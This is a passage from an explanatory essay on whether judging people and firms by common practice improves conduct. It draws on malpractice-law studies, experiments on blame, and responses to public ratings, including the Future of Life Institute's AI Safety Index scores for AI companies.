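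A rebuttable presumption would do less damage than a complete defence, because a plaintiff could still try to prove that the approved standard was careless. But the plaintiff would need money and experts, and the company would hold most of the relevant documents. SB 813 makes such a case easier to bring than the early draft would have, but it also gives developers less certainty and laggards a weaker reason to hire an auditor.

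## What doctors did when the law changed whom they were compared with

A court that judges doctors by custom has to decide whose custom counts. American courts originally applied the locality rule, which compares a doctor with other doctors in the same area. According to KevinMD's *Standard of care a "moving target"* (2007), a summary of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the rule dates from the nineteenth century and was meant to protect rural doctors from the standards of cities and academic hospitals. But it also protected bad habits unrelated to rural practice. If every doctor in a town left out a useful test, none of them was negligent.

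In the second half of the twentieth century, most states replaced the locality rule with a national standard, which compares a doctor with the profession across the country. Frakes, Frank and Seabury (2017), in *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply*, count sixteen states that adopted one between the mid-1970s and the mid-2000s. The national standard changed only the comparison group and still relied on custom, whereas the court in *Helling v. Carey* found a whole profession's custom negligent.

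Medical practice varies widely between American regions, so a doctor who was average for their region could be well below average nationally. The national standard therefore required more of doctors than local custom had where care was poor, and less where care was good. In the worked model, firms below the industry median climb to it and firms above it drop back. If doctors behave like those firms, care should have improved in the low-quality states and got worse in the high-quality ones.

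### Treatments became more alike

In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes 2013), the legal scholar Michael Frakes examined how doctors responded to the change. He used national surveys of hospital discharges to measure how often doctors in each state performed various heart, childbirth and diagnostic procedures. He compared states that adopted a national standard with states whose rule stayed the same over those years.

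The comparison removes changes that were happening everywhere. Suppose the rate of some procedure goes from 20% below the national rate to 10% below it in an adopting state, and from 20% below to 18% below in similar states whose rule didn't change. The estimated effect of the law is eight points, because two of the ten points are assumed to have happened anyway. This estimate is reliable only if, without the law, the gap with the national rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states.

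Frakes estimated that the gap between state and national treatment rates shrank by 30% to 50% after a state adopted the national standard. A state that started 20% below the national rate would end up between 10% and 14% below it.

He observed no associated change in patients' health. Treatment rates are a poor guide to quality, because doctors in a region with few heart operations may be neglecting patients or may be sparing them operations they do not need. Moving towards the national rate helps patients only in the first case.

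### Quality improved where the standard rose

To find out whether care actually got better, Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used measures that reflect the treatment patients received more directly than general death rates do. Four of them come from hospital discharge records for 1977 to 2005:

- deaths in hospital among patients with certain serious conditions, such as heart attacks and strokes;
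- avoidable hospitalisations, such as those for a ruptured appendix, which good care outside hospital should have made less likely;
- serious tears suffered by mothers during childbirth;
- preventable complications of delivery, such as excessive bleeding.

On average, about 8% of the seriously ill patients died in hospital. Serious tears occurred in about 4% of deliveries and preventable complications in about 16%.

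The estimates in the table come from a draft of the paper, Frakes and Jena (2015). A state counts as low-quality on a measure if its rate of bad outcomes was above the national average at the start. A minus sign means fewer bad outcomes, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals calculated from the draft's standard errors.

| Measure | Change in low-quality states | Same, after adjusting for state characteristics and trends | Change in high-quality states |
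|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | −7% (−13% to −1%) | −10% (−23% to +7%) | +5% |
| Avoidable hospitalisations | −42% (−50% to −33%) | −29% (−37% to −20%) | −1% |
| Serious tears in childbirth | −33% (−45% to −18%) | −26% (−49% to +8%) | +5% |
| Preventable delivery complications | −33% (−44% to −21%) | −34% (−47% to −19%) | +12% |

Frakes and Jena estimated changes in logarithms and described a coefficient of −0.545 for avoidable hospitalisations as a fall of 54.5%. The exact fall is 1 − e^(−0.545), or 42%, so the table reports lower figures for the larger falls than their paper does.

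Care in the low-quality states improved on all four measures. The evidence is strongest for avoidable hospitalisations and delivery complications. For deaths and tears, the adjusted intervals include zero, so those improvements might be due to chance or to trends that began before the law changed.

States selected because they began with bad results often move closer to the average even without a reform. Frakes and Jena checked for this by following the adopting states year by year. Those states were not gaining on the others before the reform and began to do so only once the new rule was in place. Giving more weight to states that resembled one another reduced the estimated fall in avoidable hospitalisations but did not eliminate it.

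Even so, the size of some of the effects is hard to believe. A state whose avoidable hospitalisations fell by 42% would have had to start 72% above the national rate to end up level with it, but the average state differed from the national rate by only 15%. States that still had the locality rule in the early years were considerably further from the national rate, which makes a big fall more plausible. Still, we can be more confident about the direction of the change than about its exact size.

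The number of states is also small. *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (2014), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the paper, counts eleven states that adopted national standards between 1980 and 1988 and three more between 1992 and 1998. Only some of these began with low quality on any given measure. For breast cancer screening, Indiana was the only such state with usable data. Screening increased there, but Frakes and Jena left this out of their main results because a single state could have improved for many other reasons.

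### The better states did not clearly get worse

In the high-quality states, the national standard allowed doctors to take less care than local custom had required. Three of the four measures got slightly worse after the change, but the effects were generally too small to distinguish from zero. The rise in deaths was a partial exception, but most of it came before the new rule took effect. The 12% rise in delivery complications would be serious if real, but it falls to between 3% and 5% after adjustments. In the published paper, Frakes and Jena conclude that they found no evidence of deterioration, which is weaker than showing that there was none.

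This result supports the worked model's prediction for laggards but not its prediction for the best firms. One likely reason is that firms in the model take care only to avoid blame. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020) lists other motives doctors have for practising well. They care about their patients, enjoy mastering their field and value their reputations. Many also earn more by providing extra tests and treatments. A doctor who has learned to prevent complications has little to gain from letting them happen again.

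The best of the solvent firms would save money by cutting its care to the industry median, and its customers would probably never notice. The experience with doctors therefore gives only limited reassurance that careful firms in other industries will stay careful when critics expect less of them.

### Surgeons moved to places that used to do little surgery

A state's care can also change because different doctors choose to work there. Frakes, Frank and Seabury studied this using counts of doctors in each county from the mid-1970s to the mid-2000s. They expected surgeons to avoid places where local custom, and therefore the law, favoured treating patients without surgery. A national standard would remove that legal disadvantage.

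In counties where surgery had been less common than average, surgeons' share of all doctors rose by 2 to 2.4 log points after the state adopted a national standard. One log point is roughly 1%, so a share of 20% would rise to about 20.4% or 20.5%. In the most rural quarter of counties, the increase was about 6 log points, which would raise a 20% share to just over 21%.

These changes were small and went in only one direction. Frakes and colleagues found no evidence that surgeons left high-surgery counties when the legal standard there shifted toward less surgery. In earlier work using the same kind of data, they had found that the rate of surgery in low-surgery counties rose by about 9 log points. That is much larger than the rise in surgeons' share, so new arrivals probably explain only part of it, and doctors already there probably also changed how they practiced.

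More surgery does not necessarily mean better care, but the study shows that a benchmark can affect who enters an occupation as well as how its existing members behave. A stricter standard for storing solvents might similarly attract companies that already know how to do it safely, even if the laggard never changed.

### Custom and new treatments

Judging doctors by custom can also discourage them from trying something better. According to the law review site Jotwell, the legal scholars Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argued in 2008 that a doctor who innovates necessarily departs from custom and may look negligent if the patient is harmed. A doctor who repeats an inferior but customary treatment avoids that risk.

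Mushinski and Zahran (2026) studied how the group doctors are compared with affects their adoption of innovations. They looked at births in the United States between 1990 and 2002, when the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists changed its guidance on vaginal birth after a caesarean. According to Healthcare Economist's *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?*, they found that doctors judged by national practice were less likely to adopt an innovation before it became part of that practice, and more likely to adopt it afterwards. Caps on damages may moderate these effects.

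A plausible explanation is that national custom changes only after strong evidence has accumulated, while a few doctors in one area can change local custom sooner. The locality rule may therefore have made early adoption easier in some areas, even as it protected doctors elsewhere who were decades behind. A national standard pushes late adopters to catch up once the profession agrees on a practice, but it makes adopting the practice early riskier.

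This matters for the best firms in any industry. Frakes and Jena measured whether doctors kept up the good care they already provided, and found no clear decline. Mushinski and Zahran's results suggest that such doctors may still become slower to improve their care. But their study covers a single procedure whose merits were disputed, so faster adoption was not always better for patients.

### Changing the standard and changing the penalty

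Most research on malpractice has found that the threat of being sued does little to improve the quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. The studies' measures of liability risk included insurance premiums, the number and size of payments to patients, and state laws that made suing harder or less rewarding.

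| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability risk | Some or limited evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth outcomes | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospitalisations | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures of quality and safety | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The reviewers concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. Frakes co-wrote both this review and the studies of national standards. The two sets of findings are compatible if doctors respond more to what the law requires than to how severely it punishes them.

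Frakes and his co-authors compare adopting a national standard to changing a speed limit, and capping damages to reducing the fine for speeding. Frakes and Jena tested both kinds of reform with the same hospital records. After states capped awards for pain and suffering, deaths in hospital rose by 0.8%, while avoidable hospitalisations fell by 0.5%, tears by 7.8% and delivery complications by 4.9%. None of these changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. In their fullest analysis, the confidence intervals ruled out increases in bad outcomes of more than about 1% to 6%, depending on the measure.

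A model in the first version of the paper, Frakes and Jena (2014), helps explain why the size of the penalty might matter so little. In the model, the severity of patients' illnesses, *s*, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A precaution costs the doctor *C* and gives the patient a benefit *B*(*s*), which rises with severity. A doctor who knows the true benefit will take the precaution whenever *B*(*s*) exceeds *C*.

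Suppose the benefit is 100*s* and the cost is 40. The doctor should take the precaution for every patient whose *s* is above 0.4, or 60% of them. But if doctors in one region believe the benefit is only two-thirds as large, they will start at 0.6 and take it for only 40%. Patients between 0.4 and 0.6 will miss a precaution whose benefit exceeds its cost.

Under the locality rule, a doctor who starts at 0.6 is doing what the law requires. A cap that halves damages doesn't affect her decision, because she wouldn't be liable. If the state adopts a national standard and doctors elsewhere start at 0.4, she can be liable for harm to any patient between 0.4 and 0.6. She now has a reason to treat more people even if damages stay the same.

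In reality, courts sometimes misjudge what is customary, so a nervous doctor might treat a few patients below 0.6 just in case. A cap would weaken that motive. But Frakes, in *The Surprising Relevance of Medical Malpractice Law* (2015), argues that this effect on treatment rates may be small. Financial and other motives may already have led doctors to treat the patients who need it most, so fear of liability could add only fairly healthy patients who have little need of it. He also found that liability was more strongly linked to medical spending where doctors had less financial incentive to provide extra care. That suggests legal pressure could have more influence on businesses that have a financial reason to skip precautions, as the solvent firms do.

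Another possible explanation for the weak effect of caps is that they barely change the threat doctors perceive. Insurers usually pay the damages, and they typically do not base a doctor's premium on that doctor's own record. A lawsuit therefore harms the doctor mostly through distress and damage to reputation, which a cap reduces only if it discourages patients from suing. One study found that claims fell by roughly 29% after states adopted caps, but others found no decrease.

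Some studies suggest that penalties do have an effect. Frakes and Jena cite Currie and MacLeod (2008), who found that preventable complications of labour and delivery increased after states capped damages. Another study found more harm to patients after Texas introduced a cap in 2003, though evidence from a single state is weak.

Sage and Underhill raise further problems with the research that Mello and her colleagues reviewed. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability risk included the frequency or cost of claims or the cost of insurance. Bad care can raise all of these. If lawsuits made doctors more careful but careless doctors also attracted more lawsuits, the two effects could cancel out and leave no visible association. Sage and Underhill also suspect that combining such measures with subtle changes in state law made it harder for the review to detect an effect.

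They point out that many doctors do not know their state's law or notice when it changes, and rely instead on rumours, anecdotes and insurance premiums. This also complicates the studies of national standards, since doctors can hardly respond to a rule they have never heard of. Hospitals and insurers may have learned about the change and revised their procedures, or doctors may have picked up new expectations from colleagues who had testified in court. The studies do not establish which happened. Large companies are more likely to know what the law requires, because they employ lawyers.

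### Laggards within a state and standards above custom

The research on national standards compares states or counties, so it cannot identify the worst doctors in a state or show whether they improved. An average can rise because the weakest doctors caught up, because doctors in the middle got better, or because new doctors arrived. Under the locality rule, a doctor who fell below even the local custom was already negligent. The new standard put pressure mainly on doctors who had followed local custom and could no longer use it as a defence.

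This is the part of the evidence most relevant to a firm that says everyone does it. Doctors in low-quality states could truthfully say that they did what other doctors nearby did. When courts stopped accepting local practice as a defense, care in those states seems to have improved. Critics could put the ten solvent firms without alarms in a similar position by comparing them with solvent firms across the country, but this would achieve nothing if firms elsewhere had no alarms either.

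Researchers have largely not tested how doctors respond when the law requires more than the whole profession provides. The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential statements of the law, has recommended such a standard. According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, it would let juries override customary practice in some cases and give more weight to evidence-based guidelines. Peters (2024), who supports the change, thinks it is less radical than it looks, because many states have already abandoned the custom-based standard and others ignore it in practice.

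If Peters is right, some of the states that Frakes studied may have deferred to custom less than their official rules suggest, which would make the comparison between them less clear. The hospital data also end in 2005, and most American doctors now work for hospitals or large groups. If states adopt the new recommendations at different times, researchers could repeat the comparison with current data and a standard that can require more than custom does.

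## Experiments on how people blame common wrongs

Most people who might blame a firm have never studied negligence law or moral philosophy. To learn how such people assign blame, psychologists and legal scholars show them a vignette, which is a short story or video about somebody's misconduct, and ask how severely to punish it. The researchers randomly assign participants to versions that differ in one detail, such as whether somebody else did the same thing first. If the average answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to that detail.

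### Copying a superior and copying a colleague

In *Blame the shepherd not the sheep*, Bauman, Tost and Ong (2016) used this method in five studies to test whether people are more lenient towards a wrongdoer who copied someone else.

In the first experiment, 179 American adults watched a video of two students solving number puzzles. Each student had an envelope containing $10 and could take 50 cents for every puzzle he solved. The student on the right always took the whole $10 without solving any puzzles. The student on the left either did the same first, while the student on the right watched, or worked honestly. In some versions the student on the left wore a suit, and participants read that he was an admired team leader in his final year. In others he was a newcomer in a T-shirt, like the student on the right. Participants then chose how many months, up to twelve, to ban the student on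 the right from future studies.

On average they banned him for 9.68 months when he was the only thief and 7.30 months when he had copied the other student. His ban was clearly shorter if he had copied the team leader, but not significantly shorter if he had copied a fellow newcomer.

The second study was about a junior analyst who sees someone charge more than $3,100 of private entertainment to a company credit card and claim that it was for clients. The analyst then does the same. The first offender was either a vice president or another junior analyst, and worked either for the same company or for a different one. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants set the severity of the analyst's punishment at 5.33 if the two worked for the same company and 5.89 if they did not. When both worked for the same company, participants punished the analyst less for copying a vice president than for copying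 a peer. When they worked for different companies, the first offender's rank made no significant difference.

In the third study, a vice president always offended first, but not always in the same way as the analyst. Participants rated the analyst's punishment for a false expense claim at 5.58 if the vice president had also made one, and 6.15 if he had stolen electronics of similar value. For an analyst who stole electronics, the ratings were 5.19 if the vice president had committed a similar theft and 5.97 if he had made a false claim. The analyst therefore benefited from the vice president having committed the same kind of offense, not just from working in a company with dishonest managers.

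The fourth study used new videos and varied the rank of both thieves. University students banned a junior thief for 3.81 months if he had copied a senior one and 6.30 months if he had copied another junior. For a senior thief, the rank of the person he had copied made no significant difference. The fifth study returned to the expense claims, and some participants learned that the company had disciplined the first offender. Among them, copying a vice president no longer led to a significantly milder punishment than copying a peer.

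Bauman and colleagues think that people transfer some of the blame to the superior. The more participants blamed the first offender for the second offence, the less they blamed the imitator and the more lightly they punished him. The researchers had also expected a superior's misconduct to make the act seem normal, so in the last three studies they asked participants how common such behaviour was in the organisation. The first offender's conduct affected these answers only in the third study, and even there it reduced punishment only by reducing blame. The evidence that people transfer blame is weaker than the evidence that they are lenient, because the researchers measured blame but did not vary it independently.

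### A firm that copies the market leader

A market leader may be large and admired, but it is a separate organisation and cannot give its rivals orders. A firm that copies the leader is most like the analyst who copied a vice president at another company, and the vice president's rank did not reduce that analyst's blame. A solvent firm would probably win little sympathy by pointing out that the biggest firm on the river has no alarm either. However, the second study did not include an analyst who was the only offender, so it can't rule out that copying an outsider reduces blame slightly.

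The firm might be blamed less if the company it copied had power over it. People may shift blame to a parent company that sets the safety budget, or to a dominant customer that tells its suppliers how to store solvent. The experiments apply more directly inside a firm. A technician who skips an inspection because the plant manager skips them will probably be blamed less than one who copies another technician. The fifth study also suggests that critics should publicize it when they have held the person at the top to account, because imitators then have much less of an excuse.

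Each of these wrongs was a single, fairly small fraud or theft. Bauman and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less forgiving when the misconduct is more serious or goes on for longer, as it does when a firm contaminates wells for years.

### Common behaviour and moral behaviour

The vignettes in those five studies had at most two wrongdoers, so they tested the excuse "I copied him" but not "everyone does it". *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) tested the second excuse more directly in nine experiments. Participants watched people play a public goods game, in which each player can keep money or contribute it to a pot that benefits the group. The researchers varied how common a behaviour was among the players. Participants judged the same behaviour more moral and less deserving of punishment when it was common.

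In a 2017 press release from Karolinska Institutet, Björn Lindström suggested that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time. It could also make a low industry norm harder to correct. In the worked model, firms that cut back together escape blame if critics judge by the median. The experiments suggest that ordinary observers may lower their standards in a similar way without deciding to.

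Other researchers have found the same tendency by different methods. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 2,671 people in total, in which participants changed their beliefs about how one ought to behave after being told how common or uncommon various behaviours were. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2023) used the implicit association test, which measures how readily people connect two ideas, and found that participants strongly associated "common" with "moral". Participants also made the reverse inference, that people commonly do what they ought to do.

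The paper *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* draws on a survey of more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviours were, such as cheating on taxes. People who thought a behaviour was more frequent tended to find it easier to justify. They may have found it easier to justify because they thought it was common, but some may instead have believed that cheating on taxes is justified and inferred that many people do it. Only experiments that control how common the behaviour is can separate these two explanations.

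Even those experiments can't settle whether a common wrong deserves less blame. Participants may choose a milder punishment because they think a common act does little harm or, as Arpaly suggests, because they fail to get angry about something they expect.

### Standard care in mock malpractice cases

Legal scholars disagree about whether acting reasonably means taking every precaution worth its cost or following the customs of the community. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) put the question to laypeople in experiments, and their answers were closer to the second view.

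Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how much conformity helps a doctor. They analysed answers from 1,356 American adults who read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual dose (4,500 mg). Her doctor follows or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision.

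A team with some of the same members later repeated the experiment with new participants. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople, and 248 German physicians. The table gives the average ratings from both studies. Higher ratings mean that participants found the decision more reasonable.

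| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American laypeople, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American laypeople, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German laypeople, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In a 2020 experiment, participants rated doctors 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose, whether or not an AI system recommended it, and 1.22 points higher for following the AI's recommendation. The AI system was fictional, and participants read that it had every necessary approval, so the 1.22-point increase is a poor guide to how jurors would regard a real system. The 0.68-point increase is more useful here because it measures how much a doctor gains by following standard practice.

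That gain was smaller in the repeat, at 0.29 points among Americans and about 0.33 among German laypeople, but both were statistically significant. The German physicians showed no significant preference for the standard dose overall, and they rated the two doses almost identically when the AI agreed. (The article prints their rating for the unusual dose as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.) Perhaps doctors are more aware that good treatment can depart from custom, but their sample was also much smaller, so the study could have missed a modest preference.

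Some of the laypeople's preference may have nothing to do with custom, because the unusual dose was five times the standard one, which sounds dangerous regardless of what other doctors do. Tobia and colleagues also asked whether most physicians would have made the same decision, and the answers followed the same pattern as the reasonableness ratings. This fits the idea that people connect what is reasonable with what is common, though it does not show which judgment came first.

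A real jury would also hear experts for both sides and discuss the case before deciding. Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, but lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

### When a business is the defendant

Far fewer studies have tested whether people are equally lenient towards companies. The closest evidence comes from mock trials of auditors, the accountants who check companies' financial reports. In *Can Reporting Norms Create a Safe Harbor?*, Kadous and Mercer (2012) asked 749 mock jurors to judge auditors whose clients had used more or less aggressive reporting, which makes a company's finances look better. The experiment also varied how precise the accounting standard was and how aggressively the rest of the industry reported.

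When a client's reporting was aggressive enough to break the precise standard, juries applying the imprecise standard found against the auditors less often than juries applying the precise one, especially if the reporting matched the industry norm. When the reporting was cautious enough to meet the precise standard, juries applying the imprecise standard found against the auditors more often, but only if the client was still more aggressive than its industry. Jurors without a clear rule seem to have used the industry's behaviour as the rule.

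If jurors judged solvent firms in the same way, the ten firms could still defend themselves by pointing to industry custom under a regulation requiring "reasonable precautions", but they would lose most of that defence if the regulation required an overflow alarm. The laggard would have trouble defending itself under either regulation.

Following an authority does not always protect a defendant. The American audit regulator's guidance tells auditors to rely on a client's own internal auditors when these are competent and objective. In *How Following Regulatory Guidance Can Increase Auditors' Litigation Risk Exposure*, Sanderson and Luippold found that following this guidance can increase the auditors' risk in court. Jurors may not know that this is accepted practice, and relying on the client's own staff can look careless to an outsider. A custom protects a firm in front of a jury only if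 the jurors know about it and can see some sense in it.

Clients hire auditors for their professional judgment, so jurors may treat auditors more like doctors than like companies that store solvent. A better test would describe the eleven firms on the river, vary how many of them lack an alarm, and ask participants how much blame each firm deserves, including the laggard. This would show whether people excuse only the shared shortfall, or whether a common fault also makes them more lenient about the missing wall.

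It would still not show whether any firm installs an alarm as a result. The experiments suggest that leniency is usually partial, since analysts who copied a vice president's offence still received punishment ratings above 5 out of 7. If people treat companies similarly, public blame works more like the half-blame rule in the worked model than the median rule, and firms keep some reason to buy cheap precautions. But the model also assumes that blame costs a firm money. Participants lose nothing by recommending a severe punishment, and they may keep buying from a company they condemned.

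## What poorly rated companies did after public ratings

A public rating, unlike a verdict in an experiment, can harm a company because investors, customers and officials may act on it. Ratings also cover many companies at once, so researchers can compare what the worst and best performers do next.

### Environmental ratings

In the early 2000s KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency that rated companies for socially responsible investors, greatly expanded its coverage, giving many firms their first environmental rating. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) tracked the toxic emissions of several hundred firms. It compared firms whose first rating was poor with other firms, including those KLD had rated more favourably.

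The poorly rated firms later improved more than the others. Most of the difference came from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that still had cheap ways to improve. Both results fit the worked model. A bad rating probably does more harm to a firm in a regulated industry, where officials who read it can inspect the firm.

Some of the improvement might have happened without any ratings. Suppose a firm releases an average of 100 tonnes of a chemical a year, but the amount varies between 80 and 120. If KLD rates the firm after a 120-tonne year, the next year's figure will probably be lower even if the firm changes nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It can affect any group that researchers select for its bad results, including the low-quality states in the malpractice studies.

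Chatterji and Toffel doubt that regression to the mean explains their result, and cite earlier research on the same ratings. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that firms for which KLD had listed more environmental "concerns" had slightly more pollution and more regulatory violations in later years. So a poor rating reflected more than one unlucky year. But regression to the mean can still account for part of the improvement. A firm that typically releases 110 tonnes a year, but is rated after releasing 120, will seem to improve when it returns to 110, while remaining dirtier than average. The stronger evidence is that firms with cheap ways to cut emissions improved more, which chance alone would not explain.

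Firms also respond to the ratings of their peers. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied KLD's environmental ratings and found that rated firms cut their toxic emissions more when their peers were also rated. According to *Taming polluters* (2015), a summary of the research, having rated peers even led some unrated companies to cut their emissions. A newspaper that grades all eleven solvent firms may therefore get the worst performer to improve more than if it wrote about that firm alone.

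CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a less encouraging effect on highly rated firms, which did worse after receiving some of KLD's first ratings in the early 1990s. In the study's sample of 379 firms, charitable giving fell by about 25% immediately after a firm received high marks for philanthropy, according to BYU Marriott (2022), the business school where two of the researchers work.

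The researchers' explanation is that some firms did not welcome praise for corporate philanthropy, which was controversial at the time. Regression to the mean could also contribute, because a firm is most likely to get high marks after an unusually generous year. The result may not apply to safety, since few people would object to a company having safe tanks. But it casts doubt on the idea that praise always keeps the best firms improving, which is what the credit in the average-of-others rule is meant to do. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel also found that KLD's lists of environmental "strengths" did not accurately predict later pollution, so some of the praise may have gone to the wrong firms.

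### Restaurant hygiene grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors already visited restaurants, but customers rarely saw the results. According to the magazine Choices, inspectors at the time could not punish a restaurant for violations if its score was above 60, and only 25% of restaurants would have earned an A. The old rule gave restaurants little reason to do more than the minimum, and the posted grades were meant to change that.

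Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose after the cards appeared and that customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, because customers moving from dirty restaurants to clean ones could not account for the whole fall.

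The result became a standard example of how publishing information can improve an industry. Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the finding that illness fell does not hold up. They used more hospital data, corrected problems in the original data and methods, and added records of illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities.

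The main problem was that a salmonella outbreak, the largest in the state's history, hit southern California before the grading began. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore unusually high beforehand and would have fallen as the outbreak ended, whatever restaurants did. This is another case of regression to the mean, for a whole county instead of a single firm. The rest of California was a poor comparison because the outbreak was concentrated in the south. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other southern counties, which had not changed their restaurant grading, they found similar apparent effects.

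Ho and colleagues' criticism concerns illness, so inspection scores may still have risen. But scores can rise without making anyone safer. Restaurants may clean whatever inspectors check, which might not be what makes people ill. Inspectors may also score more generously when a single point decides which letter goes in the window, because the owner then has much more reason to plead for that point. Chatterji and Toffel measured emissions, which are closer to the actual harm than inspection scores are.

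### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on matters such as how they test their models, what they publish and how they protect whistleblowers. The first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. The institute released summer and winter editions of the *AI Safety Index* in 2025 and a fourth edition in July 2026.

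In each edition, a panel of experts gives every company a letter grade in six areas. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, and averages them.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
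| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| *Number of indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Number of reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic came first in every edition of the index, and a different company came last each time. Meta was last in the first edition and has improved in every edition since. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came last in July 2025, rose sharply in the next edition and then lost most of the gain. Alibaba Cloud slipped a little after coming last. The French company Mistral has the lowest score of any edition, but it only entered the index in 2026.

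Among the six companies that appear in all four editions, the gap between the higher and lower rated widened. The average for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose from 1.67 to 2.32, while the average for Meta, xAI and Z.ai rose from 0.84 to 0.95. If ratings mainly pushed the worst performers to improve, the gap should have narrowed.

Changes in the index make the long-term comparison unreliable. The institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 after the first edition, and the leading companies made their largest combined gain between that edition and the next. The last two editions are easier to compare because the 2026 edition kept all 35 earlier indicators and added only two, on safety incidents and military use. Between those editions, Meta's score rose and the other seven companies' scores fell, though the top three companies' scores barely changed.

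Both new indicators are in the Current Harms area, where xAI was already failing, so they cannot explain much of xAI's fall. Its grades dropped in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing.

Scores also depend on who is on the panel, because each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators and not every reviewer grades every area. If one of an area's five reviewers gives a C instead of an F, the company's overall score rises by about 0.07. That is more than the 0.02 gap between Meta and Z.ai in December 2025, but far less than the half-point falls of xAI and DeepSeek, which would require lower grades in several areas.

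### Safer practices or better paperwork

A company can raise its score by improving its practices or by telling the panel more about the ones it already has. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. It cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

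Meta probably made some real changes between the last two editions, but better disclosure could account for much of its improvement. Its grade rose in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, all of which depend heavily on what a company publishes or tells the institute. Meta also answered the institute's survey, which it had not done for the December edition. In Current Harms, which relies more on test results and recorded incidents, its grade fell from D+ to D−. That fall may be due to the new indicators, and the institute did find that Meta had carried out more internal and external evaluations.

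The reverse may be true of xAI, which answered the survey for the December edition but not for the next one. A company that stops answering questions will look worse even if its practices stay the same. But not answering probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since the reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children.

The Chinese companies' scores may have depended as much on what the reviewers knew as on what the companies did. In July 2025, the institute cautioned that its index rewarded self-governance and voluntary disclosure, which are less common in China, where companies already face regulation. The December edition presented the Chinese regulatory context, and two more reviewers joined the panel. Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 points and DeepSeek's by 0.65, but both had fallen again by July 2026. Regression to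 the mean would also produce a higher score after an unusually low one, and the index has too few editions to distinguish between these explanations.

A better test is whether companies did specific things the institute had asked for. In July 2025 it listed ways each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort".

- It asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish a full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. A year later only Anthropic had.
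- It asked Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, to publish the safety framework it had promised at a summit in Seoul, and DeepSeek to develop and publish one. Neither has published a framework.
- It asked xAI to strengthen its draft framework. By December xAI had published a formal one, though the reviewers still thought that its thresholds did not bind the company to anything.

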